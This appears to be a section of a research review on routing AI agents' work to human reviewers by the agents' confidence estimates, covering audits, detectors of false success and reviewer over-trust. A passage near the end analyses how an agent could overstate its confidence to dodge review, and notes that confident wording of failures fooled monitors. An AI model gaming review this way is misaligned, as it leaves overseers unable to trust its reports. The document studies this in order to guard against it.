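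Research on learning to defer deals with this by training the predictor together with the rule for handing cases to an expert, using records that include the expert's answers. The aim is to minimise the combined system's errors, but the error count changes in jumps, which training algorithms handle badly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) replaces the count with a smooth function that has the same best solution if the model can take any form. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) gives a substitute for models of restricted form. If some allowed predictor and rule together make no errors, minimising this substitute finds such a pair.

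Routers trained on outcomes can also greatly reduce calls to a stronger model when that model takes the place of the reviewer. In TextWorld, the small models in *R2V Agent* (2026) succeeded 98.2% of the time with 41.7% of calls going to a large model. A simpler rule reached 98.4% but sent 99.9% of calls to the large model. The large model is very reliable at these games, whereas human reviewers are not very reliable at reviewing code.

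The largest field deployment is at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed 535,000 code changes and merged 331,000 of them. A change written by an AI agent can skip human review only if it meets fixed safety rules, a trained model scores its risk as low enough, and a reviewing agent finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The source of the change also needs a clean record over 60 days. Meta raised the risk limit for some sources from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%.

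Changes that this system reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These rates can't show that skipping human review is harmless, because the system selects easy changes that would probably have caused few incidents anyway. The study also doesn't test self-assessment, since none of the signals is the authoring agent's own estimate.

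### Rival signals

An agent's estimate has to be compared with signals that take less compute or are more independent. Advani compared the word-counting classifiers for false success with the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by using each to flag the most suspicious runs for a person to read.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found: classifier | Found: judge | Flags that were correct: classifier | Correct: judge |
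|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% | 55% |

Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same amount of review, but the two weren't tested on comparable runs. The figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, a judge that flags 5% of runs can find at most about a tenth of the false successes, however good it is.

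AUROC doesn't depend on this mix. Assuming bell curves again, with 7% false successes and 10% of runs flagged, the judge's AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to finding about 20% of the false successes, and the classifier's 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks to about 46%. The classifier also takes only about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge.

The classifier needs labelled examples from each new domain. With 50 to 100 of each kind, its AUROC there rose from below 0.70 to between 0.79 and 0.83. Combining it with a judge's score raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

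*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used features such as file types and patch size to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most effort to review. Flagging 20% of them caught 69% of those that took the most effort. Review effort is different from the chance that a change is wrong, but a team needs to know both R and q.

| Signal | AUROC | What it predicted |
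|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence (Chatrath and colleagues) | 0.56–0.71 | Correct clinical audit |
| Same model reviewing the patch (Kaddour and colleagues) | 0.51–0.58 | Passing hidden tests |
| The same, told to find bugs | 0.55–0.64 | Passing hidden tests |
| Best language-model judge (Advani) | 0.64 | False success |
| Word-counting classifier, new tasks | 0.83–0.85 | False success |
| Patch size and file types (*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*) | 0.96 | High review effort |

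The rows cover different tasks, and no study here measured all the signals on the same submissions, so the rows can't be used to rank the signals. A signal can also stop working after training. After Hathidara trained a model to state its confidence on recordings of TextWorld, the AUROC of the model's word probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.40.

Extra tests give reviewers more specific information than an agent's stated confidence, because a failing test points to a particular fault. If 20% of submissions are wrong and extra tests catch half of those, the error rate among the rest falls to about 11% before human review. Generated tests can reject correct work, so they need checking too.

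### Accepted work leaves no label

If people check only submissions below 94%, the team learns how often work with estimates of 50% or 80% succeeds, but not how often work with estimates of 99% does. The team finds errors in accepted work only when someone runs into them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures have this problem, since engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident.

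Labeling work as successful because it was accepted without review would be worse than leaving it unlabeled. The Brier reward would no longer be a proper scoring rule, because an agent could earn more by overstating its confidence. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of success earns 0.76 on average if it states 60% and the work is checked. If it states 100% and nobody reviews the work, the work is recorded as a success and the agent earns 1.

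Random audits solve this, as they do for requirements that only a person can judge. If the team audits one in twenty accepted submissions, counts each result twenty times and leaves the other accepted submissions out of the training reward, an agent that states 100% earns 0.6 on average, which is again less than it would earn by stating its true confidence.

Audits also show whether the threshold is safe. At a threshold of 94%, accepted work should be wrong less than about 6% of the time. If auditors catch 80% of errors, 59 audits in a row that find no errors would establish this with 95% confidence. That many audits could take a busy team a week and a small team several months. This count assumes that submissions are independent, so ten similar changes to one project provide less evidence than ten changes to different projects.

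### Reviewers who trust the estimate

The value of d can fall once reviewers see a high estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts that were wrong 30% of the time. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. They therefore caught only about a quarter of the errors instead of all of them. The false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later repairs.

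The reviewers there seem to have been prompted language models, but people show a similar tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who saw an AI-written explanation alongside an AI answer relied on the answer more, and were worse at spotting errors, than people who had only the source document.

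A team can use the agent's confidence estimate to choose what to review without showing the estimate to reviewers. Submissions picked for audit should go into the same queue as the doubtful ones, without a label, so that reviewers don't expect them to be fine.

### Agents that learn to avoid review

An agent has a reason to overstate its chances if review lowers its reward, for instance because training favours finishing quickly or without human help. Suppose it receives the Brier reward, minus a penalty c if its estimate is below the review threshold τ. If its true chance of success is p, raising its estimate from p to τ lowers its expected Brier reward by (τ − p)² but avoids the penalty, so it gains by exaggerating when p is between τ − √c and τ. With τ = 0.94 and c = 0.04, every submission with a chance between 74% and 94% would get an estimate of 94%.

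A cluster of confidence estimates just above the threshold would therefore be a warning sign. The remedy is to never penalize the agent for a review. Even without a training penalty, teams can create the same pressure to overstate confidence if they choose between models by how much work each one completes without review.

Other signals are open to similar pressure. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the classifiers and the judges changed in 20% to 25% of cases. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent with a penalty for being reviewed, so it is unknown how quickly such habits would develop.

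### What to measure before relying on the estimates

Setting the threshold requires three figures that the agent can't supply. A team can time its reviews to get R and estimate L from the cost of past errors. To measure d, it can plant known errors in submissions and count how many the reviewers find. Teams are most likely to overestimate d, and it is worth measuring again after routing begins because reviewers may have become less careful.

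To evaluate the estimates, the team needs people to check a random sample of its own tasks, regardless of the agent's stated confidence. The team can then measure what share of estimates are at the very top of the scale and how often those submissions are right, ideally for each type of task. It can also test whether using the estimates to choose what to review finds more errors than a simple rule, such as reviewing the largest changes first. The top of the scale deserves particular attention because, among the most confident 10% of steps in Hathidara's household experiments, higher confidence didn't reliably mean more success, even after training.

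The team should then test the threshold on cases it didn't use when choosing it. Chatrath and colleagues rejected their threshold for GLM-5.2 because 76.2% of the results it gave on new cases were correct, which was just above the target, but the margin of error was 3.7 points. Of all the thresholds they tried, 46% reliably met the target on new cases when they aimed exactly at it, and 95% did when they aimed five points higher. Aiming high enough for GLM-5.2 to meet the target would have increased its review load from 10.9% to 32%. The team should repeat the whole test when the model or the mix of tasks changes, since two systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review.
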